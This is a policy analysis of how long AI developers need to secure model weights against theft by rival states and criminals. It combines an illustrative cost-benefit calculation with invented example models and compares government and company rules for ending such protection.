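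Devices that nobody updates stay vulnerable until their owners replace or disconnect them. A router bought in 2026 and used for 12 years could still contain a known flaw in 2038. Developers cannot wait for all such devices to disappear, but they can ask how much harm an attacker could do through those that remain. Old home routers would allow less harm than old equipment in a power station.

Defences could also end some biological hazards. If governments had enough vaccine for a known virus and could distribute it quickly, a model that helped someone make that virus would add much less danger. No such defence exists for new or altered viruses, and nobody can give a credible date for one. Screening and early detection would lower the risk without ending it. A developer whose model gives real help with making such viruses therefore cannot plan to stop guarding the weights once defences catch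 up. To stop, it would need evidence that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

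## Working out how long protection should last

The need to guard a set of weights falls as rivals catch up, other developers publish equally dangerous models, and defenders fix what they can, but these changes happen at different times. A rough calculation can combine them, though it is an illustration rather than an established method, and most of its inputs are guesses. RAND leaves it to developers to weigh these factors. Its work on algorithmic insights describes what each level of protection requires but does not try to quantify the damage from a theft.

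### Three dates

The calculation counts a model's age in months from the day its owner first had it. Three ages matter:

- *T_r*: a rival state has an equally capable model of its own, public or not.
- *T_o*: anyone can download a model that is equally capable in the dangerous domain, such as hacking or virology.
- *T_d*: defences have made the capability tolerable.

The strategic need for protection ends near *T_r*, or slightly earlier, because a thief needs time to put stolen weights to use. The need to prevent misuse ends at *T_o* or *T_d*, whichever comes first. After *T_o*, criminals gain nothing new by stealing the weights, and after *T_d* they can do little harm with them. Someone still has to decide how much remaining harm is tolerable.

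A rival state can download any model the public can, so *T_r* normally comes no later than *T_o*. It often comes earlier, because developers use their models before publishing them and governments may never publish theirs. Suppose a rival trains an equal model after seven months, but nobody publishes one until month 20. For the 13 months in between, the weights are of little use to the rival but still valuable to an extortion gang. The need to prevent misuse therefore usually lasts longer than the need to protect a strategic advantage, unless defences against misuse are ready first. If software makers could fix the relevant flaws within four months, the misuse need would end three months before the strategic one.

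It also follows that the rival's lag can be no longer than that of the best open-weight model, if both are measured on the same tests. A developer should not combine a three-month open-weight lag from public benchmarks with an eight-month Chinese lag from private ones.

*T_r* can come after *T_o*. An open-weight model might match a closed one at virology but be much worse at AI research. The closed model would then no longer need protection against misuse, but a rival would still have good reason to steal it. Its weights may also contain an unpublished design or confidential training data that no public model reveals.

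A shortage of chips can have the same effect. Even if *T_o* has passed because someone published an equal model, a rival with few chips might be unable to run that model on a useful scale, and stealing a smaller one with the same abilities would still help. But the shortage also makes theft less valuable in general. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing needed to use a model grows a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that has been falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay much more to run it.

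### The cost test

A developer rarely needs to keep its strongest protection until the last day, because the possible loss shrinks as the end approaches. The higher security level is worth keeping for another month as long as

*P* × (*S* + *M*) > *C*

*P* is how much the higher level lowers the chance of theft that month. *S* is the strategic loss still to come if theft happens now, and *M* is the marginal hazard still to come, added up until *T_o* or *T_d*. *C* is the month's extra cost, including slower research.

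The test slightly overstates the benefit, because a thief who fails this month may succeed later. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses the same reasoning in an economic model of companies' spending on AI security. A company should not buy extra defence when it costs more than the expected benefit of a lower chance of a breach.

Small chances of theft add up over a long protection period. If the chance is *p* a year, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is

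1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 2% a year, this comes to 18% over ten years. At 10% a year, it comes to 65%.

Even strong security can fail under repeated attack. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines each security level as a 95% chance of defeating the matching class of attacker's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If attackers made six such attempts a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 26% of years. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders may learn from a failed attack and attackers may reuse a weakness they have found.

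Nobody knows the real rate of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that record is too short to rule out a high rate. If four companies had each held weights worth stealing for three years, 12 company-years without a theft would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a theft rate of up to 22% per company per year. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed or unreported.

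### Different attackers, different periods

States and criminals have very different resources, so *P* depends on which of them the developer wants to stop. Dean uses RAND's definitions, in which criminal groups and insiders have a budget of up to $1 million and a team of about ten, while a top-priority state operation has up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. Moving from SL3 to SL5 might greatly reduce the chance of a state theft but make little difference against a gang that SL3 would already stop.

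A developer can therefore run the test twice. It compares the cost of security against states with the strategic loss, and the much lower cost of security against criminals with the marginal hazard. The result may be security against states for a few months, followed by security against criminals for years.

Developers' policies partly reflect this division. For models that could add severe harm through biological or cyber attacks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends at least "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Google argues that the people a model would help most with biological weapons are unlikely to be skilled thieves. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to make costlier security unnecessary. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated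 AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends roughly SL4 for automated research, though the company does not promise to meet this standard unless its competitors do. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards, and it tests the ASL-3 security standard against non-state attackers. But misuse hazards can also call for stronger security. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, because well-funded groups might try to steal it.

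A state that steals the weights could also pass them on. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that leading intelligence services would not want terrorists to have the model either, although they might share it with allies. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would hurt it diplomatically. These are good reasons to think the chance of spread is low, but it is not zero, and each ally that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from. The test for state-proof security should therefore include the misuse loss multiplied by the chance that a state's copy spreads.

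### Four invented models

The following cases all use the same invented costs and theft rates. State-proof security costs an extra $20 million a month and cuts the chance of a state theft from 3% to 1% a month. Criminal-proof security costs an extra $0.5 million a month and cuts the chance of a criminal theft from 4.4% to 2% a year, or by about 0.2 percentage points a month. A rival needs one month to start using stolen weights. The losses are the same each month and exclude the developer's lost sales.

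| Model | *T_r* | *T_o* | *T_d* | Strategic loss per month | Misuse loss per month | State-proof security pays until | Criminal-proof security pays until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier model | 7 months | 8 months | Not needed | $300 million | Almost none | 2.7 months | Not needed for misuse |
| Strong cyber skills | 8 months | 10 months | 24 months | $500 million | $500 million | 5 months | 9.5 months |
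| Helps make pathogens | 7 months | 36 months | 10 years | $300 million | $1 billion | 2.7 months | Almost 36 months |
| Unreleased, speeds AI research | 12 months | 14 months | Not needed | $510 million | Almost none | 9 months | Not needed for misuse |

The state-proof column assumes that a state thief keeps the weights to itself.

For the ordinary model, a theft on the first day would give the rival the capability six months early, a loss of $1.8 billion. State-proof security costs $20 million and lowers the chance of theft that month by two percentage points, a reduction worth $36 million. By the time the model is three months old, a theft would give the rival the capability only three months early. The same protection is then worth $18 million, less than it costs, even though the rival is still four months from having an equal model of its own.

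The model with strong cyber skills needs both kinds of protection. State-proof security is no longer worthwhile after five months, and the developer could then move the weights to criminal-proof security for another four and a half. The two years that defenders need make no difference, because criminals can download an equally good model after ten months.

The misuse loss for the pathogen model is based on Righetti's estimate that AI assistance could add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a criminal theft has a 10% chance of making the weights public, and society values preventing a death at $10 million. A theft would then cause 1,200 expected deaths a year, a loss of $1 billion a month. Criminal-proof security costs so much less than this that it is worth keeping until about a week before an equally capable model can be downloaded.

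That model could also need state-proof security for much longer than the table shows. The extra protection would be worthwhile for 26 months if a state's stolen copy had a 1% chance of becoming public, but for less than four months if the chance were 0.1%. Google's argument that would-be bioterrorists are poor thieves is reasonable for direct theft, but it does not apply to a copy that someone else has stolen and passed on. Nobody can confidently tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, so the case for guarding such a model against states rests largely on judgement.

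If nobody ever published an equally capable pathogen model, criminal-proof security would be worth its cost for nearly all of the ten years until defences were ready. It would cut the chance of a criminal theft over that time from 36% to 18%. On these assumptions, it would prevent about 1,200 expected deaths for $60 million. Even if the hazard were a hundred times smaller, each death prevented would cost about $5 million, half the assumed value of preventing one.

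The unreleased model has a longer *T_r* because rivals cannot distill it. The case assumes that the model makes the thief's research 1.7 times as fast, so each month of use costs the model's owner 1.7 times as much as a month of the ordinary model. If the factor were five, state-proof security would be worth its cost for 10.3 months instead of nine. Google expects research acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, which a thief would not get with the weights. That would reduce the factor, but even a factor of 1.35 would shorten the period only to 8.5 months. A government that feared losing the lead in AI permanently would estimate a much larger loss, but the period still could not exceed 11 months because a thief would need the last month for setup.

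### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for two of the models. Where the assumption is a date, it is *T_r* for the ordinary model and *T_o* for the pathogen model.

| Change | Ordinary model: state-proof security pays until | Pathogen model: criminal-proof security pays until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | 35.8 months |
| Losses ten times as high | 5.7 months | 36 months |
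| Losses a tenth as high | Never pays | 33.5 months |
| Security twice as expensive | Never pays | 35.5 months |
| Date twice as late | 9.7 months | 71.8 months |
| Date twice as early | Never pays | 17.8 months |

For the ordinary model, the benefit of state-proof security is close to its cost, so any of these inputs can change the decision. A developer that is unsure about them has no strong case for or against expensive protection. For the pathogen model, the only input that matters much is the date when an equally capable model becomes public. A mistake about that date could change how long protection should last by years, while a hundredfold disagreement about the death toll would change it by about two months. The developer would therefore learn more from testing the virology skills of new open-weight models than from refining its estimate of the death toll.

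Epoch AI and Raschka measured open-weight lags of three to four months in 2026, which suggests a short *T_r* for ordinary models. With *T_r* that short, state-proof security would not be worthwhile for them. The gap may also be narrowing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close Mozilla's estimated gap of 4.4 months in less than a year, though that is a long way to extrapolate, especially from public benchmarks.

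If the American lead grew instead, for example because companies blocked distillation, developers would have to guard more models at once. A company that finishes a new frontier model every three months would have about one ordinary model under state-proof security at any time with a seven-month lead, and about three with a 14-month lead.

Ending open releases would mainly extend how long weights need protection against misuse. Rival states would keep the models they had trained, so *T_r* would hardly change, but *T_o* might never arrive for new models. The model with strong cyber skills would need security that keeps out criminals for 24 months, until defences were ready, instead of 9.5 months, and the pathogen model would need it for about ten years.

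A complete end to open releases looks unlikely for now. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, and that a major American laboratory returned to publishing weights. If only Chinese developers stopped, American developers would still publish weights, but equally capable models would arrive later. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *T_o* for general capability would therefore roughly double.

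### Building state-proof security in time

A developer cannot switch the highest level of security on for one model and off again, though the test assumes it can. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe networks with no outside connection, specially shielded buildings, and chips with security features that take years to develop. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Dean guesses that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5.

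State-proof security is worth its cost for less than six months, both for the ordinary model and for the one with strong cyber skills. A developer that started building only when a model was finished would therefore have the facility ready too late. It has to build the facility beforehand, then move new models in and older ones out. It should weigh the cost of building against the expected losses from all the models the facility will hold. The monthly test for each model should count only the added cost of keeping that model there.

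The case for building protection early is strongest for a model that speeds up AI research. Thiergart and colleagues list protecting a company close to fully automating its AI research as a primary use of SL5. In the invented case, a theft could help the rival for 11 months. If the developer started a six-month activation on the day it finished the model, more than half of that time would pass before the protection was ready.

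## When existing rules let protection end

Governments already have rules for when a secret or a restricted product no longer needs protection. Some end protection on a fixed date. Others end it when foreign suppliers offer a comparable product, when someone publishes the same thing, or when an official decides that the danger has passed. Only a few of these rules cover model weights, but each shows how an end condition would work for protection against rival states and against criminals or terrorists.

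### Secrets that expire on a date

US government information normally stays classified for only a limited time. *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009) requires the official who classifies information to name a date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official cannot name one, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if no one has reviewed them.

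Agencies can exempt nine kinds of information from the 25-year limit, and two of them resemble the two reasons for guarding weights. One covers information whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon, which is a matter of military advantage. The other covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. The exemption for weapon technology normally ends at 50 years, but key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction stay secret, as do the identities of human sources. Even these lose their classification at 75 years unless the agency asks for longer and a government panel agrees. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* presents the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

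The order therefore treats the danger of a weapon design as longer-lasting than a military advantage. The danger of misusing model weights also outlasts their strategic advantage, but the timescales are very different. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months, so a 25-year limit would protect a model for decades after its strategic value had gone.

No single date would suit all weights. In the invented cases described earlier, the period for which protection was worth its cost ranged from under three months to almost three years. The order also lets an official name an event instead of a date, which suits weights better. The event could be the day when anyone can download an equally capable model.

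Under the order, officials also must not classify information if they significantly doubt that it needs secrecy. A government can sometimes undo a mistaken release, because an agency may reclassify released information if, among other conditions, it can recover the information without drawing undue attention. A developer cannot recover weights it has published, so doubt about whether they still need protection is a reason to keep guarding them.

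Under the order, a leak does not automatically end secrecy, and this rule also suits model weights. If a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model, guarding the owner's copies still keeps it from extortion gangs. Guarding those copies becomes pointless only when the stolen copy is public.

### Nuclear secrets with no expiry date

The Atomic Energy Act sets no date for releasing nuclear secrets. The act, as printed in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the government to review these secrets continuously and release anything it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy now does this job, which Congress first gave to the Atomic Energy Commission. The department's regulations in eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, rule out automatic declassification. An authorised official has to make the decision, and the department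 reviews its guides to what is secret at least once every five years.

eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists what officials must consider. They have to ask whether the information is already widely known, whether it would significantly help potential adversaries develop or improve nuclear weapons, and whether it would help terrorists develop one. They also weigh the benefits of publication. Separate questions about states and terrorists are useful because the answers can differ. An early bomb design would teach Russia nothing, but a terrorist group might learn a great deal from it. The regulations accordingly presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret even if the weapons are retired.

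An old model that gives real help with making a virus remains dangerous even when others have newer models, just as a retired bomb design remains dangerous. But using a bomb design also requires nuclear material, which is scarce and well guarded, while using model weights requires only chips, which anyone can rent. That difference is a reason to guard dangerous weights at least as carefully as bomb designs.

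Others also reproduce AI models much faster than nuclear secrets. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and none publishes its designs, while several companies train comparable AI models within months of one another and some publish the weights. Officials could end protection under the "widely known" question once comparable weights are public, but a review every five years would be much too slow. The hypothetical model with strong cyber skills had a public equal after ten months, so if its next review came at five years, its owner would needlessly guard it against criminals for more than four years.

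The regulations treat leaks much as the executive order does, except that the department considers declassifying a secret if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Until then, people with access may not confirm that a leaked secret is genuine, because readers would then know they can rely on it. Refusing to confirm a leak would do little to protect model weights, since anyone can run the leaked file and see how well it works.

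Neither system covers most AI models. The executive order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Department of Energy can classify information that a private company produced without a government contract, but only if it concerns nuclear weapons, the materials for them, or the use of those materials to produce energy.

### When foreign suppliers catch up

Export controls, which apply to private companies' products, often end for a different reason, which American export law calls "foreign availability." A product has foreign availability if a country can get something of comparable quality from non-American sources, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The control then costs American companies sales without preventing the country from getting a comparable product.

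Fast computers are the best-known example. In 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to military buyers in China or Russia if it could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190 billion. Foreign manufacturers had improved, and ordinary processors had become so fast and widely sold that a buyer could assemble a powerful machine from parts.

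*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, gave the government a way to set such limits. A limit had to be at least as high as the performance of computers that governments could no longer control. The next step was to check whether any important military use needed more performance than that. If none did, the control had no purpose. A developer can apply the same reasoning to weights by asking how capable the best obtainable model is and whether any serious attack needs a better one.

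Foreign availability is a reasonable end condition for strategic value, because it depends on whether the rival country can already get the capability. But it can end protection against misuse too early, because a rival state may have an equal model long before terrorists can download one. For the invented pathogen model, this rule would end protection against terrorists 29 months too soon.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

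In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. One exception, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), let companies from the United States and certain allied countries move weights abroad without a licence, though not to countries under an arms embargo.

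The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was meant both to protect strategic advantage and to prevent misuse. It cites the use of AI in advanced military and intelligence work and the danger that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if the closed model's training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Each stronger published model would therefore have raised the level at which controls began, without any change to the rule. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the bureau would probably also have amended the rule over time to raise the 10²⁶ threshold.

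The bureau considered the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. If officials had also used it to compare closed models with published ones, and the most powerful published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the floor would have exempted a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ from licensing. A closed model that took 5 × 10²⁶ would have needed a licence until someone published a model that took more.

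This end condition suits both goals better than foreign availability does. The control would have ended when a model was published, because criminals and rival states could all download it, but a private Chinese model would not have ended it, because criminals could not use it.

The weakness is the proxy. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which uses a lower threshold to study the spread of models like GPT-3, calls training compute flawed as a measure because developers can waste any amount of it. It still considers the measure good enough for large language models of that kind. A rule that decides when protection ends needs more precision, and counting operations could mislead it in several ways:

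- **Efficient new models.** Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold would miss the new model entirely.
- **Inefficient old models.** If another company published that efficient model, an older closed model that was no more capable could still need a licence because its training had used more operations.
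- **Wasteful published models.** A badly trained model that used 10²⁷ operations could free much more capable closed models from control when its developer published it.
- **Particular skills.** Removing hacking data from a model's training changes what criminals can do with it but may hardly change the number of operations.

Counting operations does have a practical advantage. A developer knows the count before exporting anything, whereas people may disagree about which benchmarks a capability test should use. A regulator could use the count to decide which models to examine, then use tests of dangerous skills to decide when protection may end.

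The exemption for published weights also let owners end the control on unpublished weights by publishing them, which would spread the danger most widely. The rule's security conditions, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did not apply to or prevent intentional publication. An American company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to a Brazilian bank, but could have published the same weights for the whole world. Exempting weights that were already public made sense, because a licence requirement could not recall them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemption left the controls covering only a narrow class of models.

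The conditions for storing weights abroad also included a time threshold. A data centre had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow and well defined. For a two-terabyte model, extraction in six months requires a rate of about one megabit per second.

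A thief who copied a new model at just under that rate would need a little over six months. A rival state that was seven months behind and needed another month to put the weights to use would gain nothing, because it would have caught up by then. A terrorist group could still gain a great deal if nobody had published an equally dangerous model. The same limit on output could therefore be strict enough to protect a strategic lead but too loose to prevent misuse.

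Companies never had to follow the rule's controls on weights. They had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's position since then as a policy of non-enforcement. These objections do not show that a floor set by published models is a bad idea, and nobody had a chance to see how well one works.

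### The EU's Commitment 6

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar floor. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, applies to models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Signatories must protect such a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download.

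The exemption requires the public model to be better, not just equal, which leaves some margin for measurement error.

The word "inferior" is ambiguous. If it refers to general ability, the hypothetical pathogen model could become exempt after about eight months, when downloadable models overtook it on ordinary benchmarks. Terrorists would have to wait another 28 months for a downloadable model that gave them the same help with a virus. If a model had to be worse at everything, the exemption would hardly ever apply, because most models are better than their competitors at something. Comparing models on each serious risk would avoid both problems. A model would be exempt only if a single downloadable model gave attackers more help with both biology and hacking.

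Commitment 6 addresses the systemic risks of theft and unauthorised release and does not aim to keep one country ahead of another. Its minimum requirement would still protect most of a model's strategic value for long enough, because a rival state can also use a better model once it is published.

The commitment also allows the level of security to change during the period. Developers must keep the risks acceptable, so if the evidence supported it, they could guard a new model against states at first and later only against criminals. Improved defences might justify lighter security, but they do not end the commitment.

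The table compares three conditions for ending protection, using the four invented models from the earlier calculation. It assumes that "inferior" refers to the dangerous or strategically important skill, and ignores the short wait between an equal public model and a better one. The last column gives the longest period for which any extra security was worth its cost.

| Model | Fixed ten-year limit | Rival state has an equal | Anyone can download a better one | Extra security worth its cost |
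|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier model | 120 months | 7 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |
| Strong cyber skills | 120 months | 8 months | 10 months | 9.5 months |
| Helps make pathogens | 120 months | 7 months | 36 months | Almost 36 months |
| Unreleased, speeds AI research | 120 months | 12 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Ending protection at publication comes closest to the right time for the two models that criminals or terrorists would want. For the other two, it would keep expensive security in place about five months longer than it was worth, unless the developer could move to a cheaper level first. Basing the end date on the rival's own progress works better for those two, but the same rule would end protection of the pathogen model more than two years too soon.

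### Company policies

The leading developers' policies base security on what a model can do, so age alone does not qualify a model for weaker protection. Some versions of these policies have allowed weaker safeguards when another company's model is equally dangerous.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer produces or releases a model with that capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

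If the other developer has published its weights, OpenAI could meet the last condition with very light security, because published weights have no protection. The decision would then depend mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which depends on whether the published model matches OpenAI's in the dangerous skill.

The clause could also apply when the other model is closed but poorly protected. A state that can steal a weakly guarded American model has less need to attack an equally capable one with better security, so extra security spending on the second model may do little for the country. Criminals may not be able to steal either model, so a competitor's poor security is a stronger argument for relaxing protection against states than against criminals.

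The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the 2026 policy, competitors' behaviour instead affects whether the strongest protection starts.

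Google's framework gives the most weight to defences. Google expects them to make costlier security against cyber misuse unnecessary, but this is only a forecast. A developer that wanted to use it as a condition for ending protection would need to measure how many important systems remained vulnerable.

### California's limit to unreleased weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish such policies. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The policies must include how the companies secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering.

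The law does not specify whether "unreleased" refers to the weights or the model. If it refers to the weights, a closed model stays covered until its owner publishes the weights, as in the EU code. If it refers to the model, coverage ends when customers can start using it. The first reading makes more sense, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights.

The second reading would partly suit the strategic goal, since an unreleased model is the most valuable target for a rival state. It would protect poorly against misuse, because a released model's safeguards do not restrain a thief who runs a copy elsewhere.

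SB 53 does not set a security level or exempt models that others have matched. A developer could set its own condition for ending protection in its policy, for instance that it will reduce protection against criminals when a downloadable model is clearly better than its own model at every dangerous task. It must review the policy every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders could then judge the condition before a theft happens.

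### The export controls of June 2026

The US government resumed controlling AI models in June 2026, this time through a private letter to one company. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

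An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models, according to Just Security.

The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Criminals could also exploit the reported problem, but the legal argument was mostly about rival states. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

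On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. DW reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limit a "short-term step" and expecting wider access within weeks. This gave customers a rough timetable, but no test that the model had to pass before wider release.

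Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1. He cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

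The government does not appear to have said publicly beforehand what would end the controls. It did not publish the letter, and Mayer Brown's account of it gives the legal grounds but no expiry date or test for lifting the controls. Just Security had urged the department to explain what steps would remove the threat. Other agencies did not review the decision to impose the controls, and S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no such review was required.

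The controls probably ended because the government was satisfied with the new safeguards. The models had not become less capable in 18 days, and the published tests show no open-weight model that matched them at cyberattacks by then. Better safeguards were a sensible reason to restore customers' access, but someone who stole the weights could remove or bypass them. The end of the controls therefore gives Anthropic no reason to relax the security of the weights.

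Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified which technical features of a model concern it, it could replace private letters with a published control in a temporary export category called 0Y521. Developers would then know in advance which models the control covered. Under the export regulations, an item stays in that category for one year unless the bureau extends the listing or moves the item to a permanent category. The bureau would have to decide each year whether the control was still needed, and could then also check what rival states had built and what criminals could download.

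## Downgrading or releasing older models

When a model no longer needs the strongest protection, its owner can keep it at full security anyway, lower the security, give vetted researchers access, or publish the weights. These choices differ mainly in how much the owner can undo if it later discovers a danger.

| Choice | Who can use the weights | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full security | Authorised staff | Everything, since the other three choices stay open |
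| Lower security | Authorised staff, and any thief who gets past the weaker defences | It can raise security again but cannot recover a stolen copy |
| Give vetted researchers access | Staff and approved outsiders | It can close accounts on its own machines but cannot be sure of recovering downloaded copies |
| Publish | Anyone | Nothing |

An owner who lowers a model's security can restore it later if the weights haven't been stolen, but an owner who publishes the weights can't take them back. In the invented cases, a model without criminal-proof security had a 4.4% chance of being stolen by criminals each year. An owner who discovered a danger after one year at that level would therefore have about a 96% chance of restoring the protection before any criminal had a copy.

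*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends two kinds of researcher access for models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to science. Credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they apply for medical data from the UK Biobank, or they could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the file. Each download creates another copy that could be stolen. If ten universities each held a copy and each had an independent 2% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18%. A sandbox creates no outside copies, but the owner has to pay for the computing and supervision.

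### What waiting can reveal

New tools can make an old model more capable, and new tests can reveal an ability it had all along. An owner that still controls the weights can act on such a discovery, so waiting has a value that simple arithmetic can capture. Delaying publication by a year is worthwhile if

*q* × *D* > *B*

*B* is what researchers and users would gain from having the weights a year sooner. *D* is the damage publication would cause if the model proved dangerous, and *q* is the chance that the owner learns of the danger during the year. If *B* is $20 million and *D* is $10 billion, waiting is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.2%.

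A model may well be dangerous without anyone finding out, so *q* depends on how hard people look. If the owner never tests the model again, waiting provides little evidence about its dangers. The owner still gets some evidence without doing any work, because outsiders constantly try new training methods on public models of similar ability.

*D* includes only the marginal hazard, so the owner gains little by waiting once public models are clearly better than its model at every dangerous task. Waiting is most valuable for a model that came close to a dangerous threshold in tests and that no public model matches.

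### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed it by August 2, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI.

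The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. Open weights also create competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips and cloud services. Customers gain control because they can adapt a model, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

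The letter defends open-weight models in general, and some of its arguments apply poorly to old ones. Releasing a model makes access cheaper and increases competition only if the model is better than what people can already download, and an old frontier model often is not. Defenders also have little use for it if they can get something stronger. The argument about control applies better to old models, because a business that has built its work around one model may not want a more capable replacement that behaves differently.

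Publishing a model has two other benefits, however weak the model is. Researchers may need the exact model that people used in 2023 to repeat an experiment or study how a particular behaviour arose. Publication also preserves the model if its owner goes out of business or loses interest, because others will have copies. An old model that public models have overtaken is fairly safe to publish and still has some value, though mostly to researchers, historians and its former users.

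Dario Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposes the ban, partly because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists and criminals. But he rejects the assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants each model tested before release to settle these questions.

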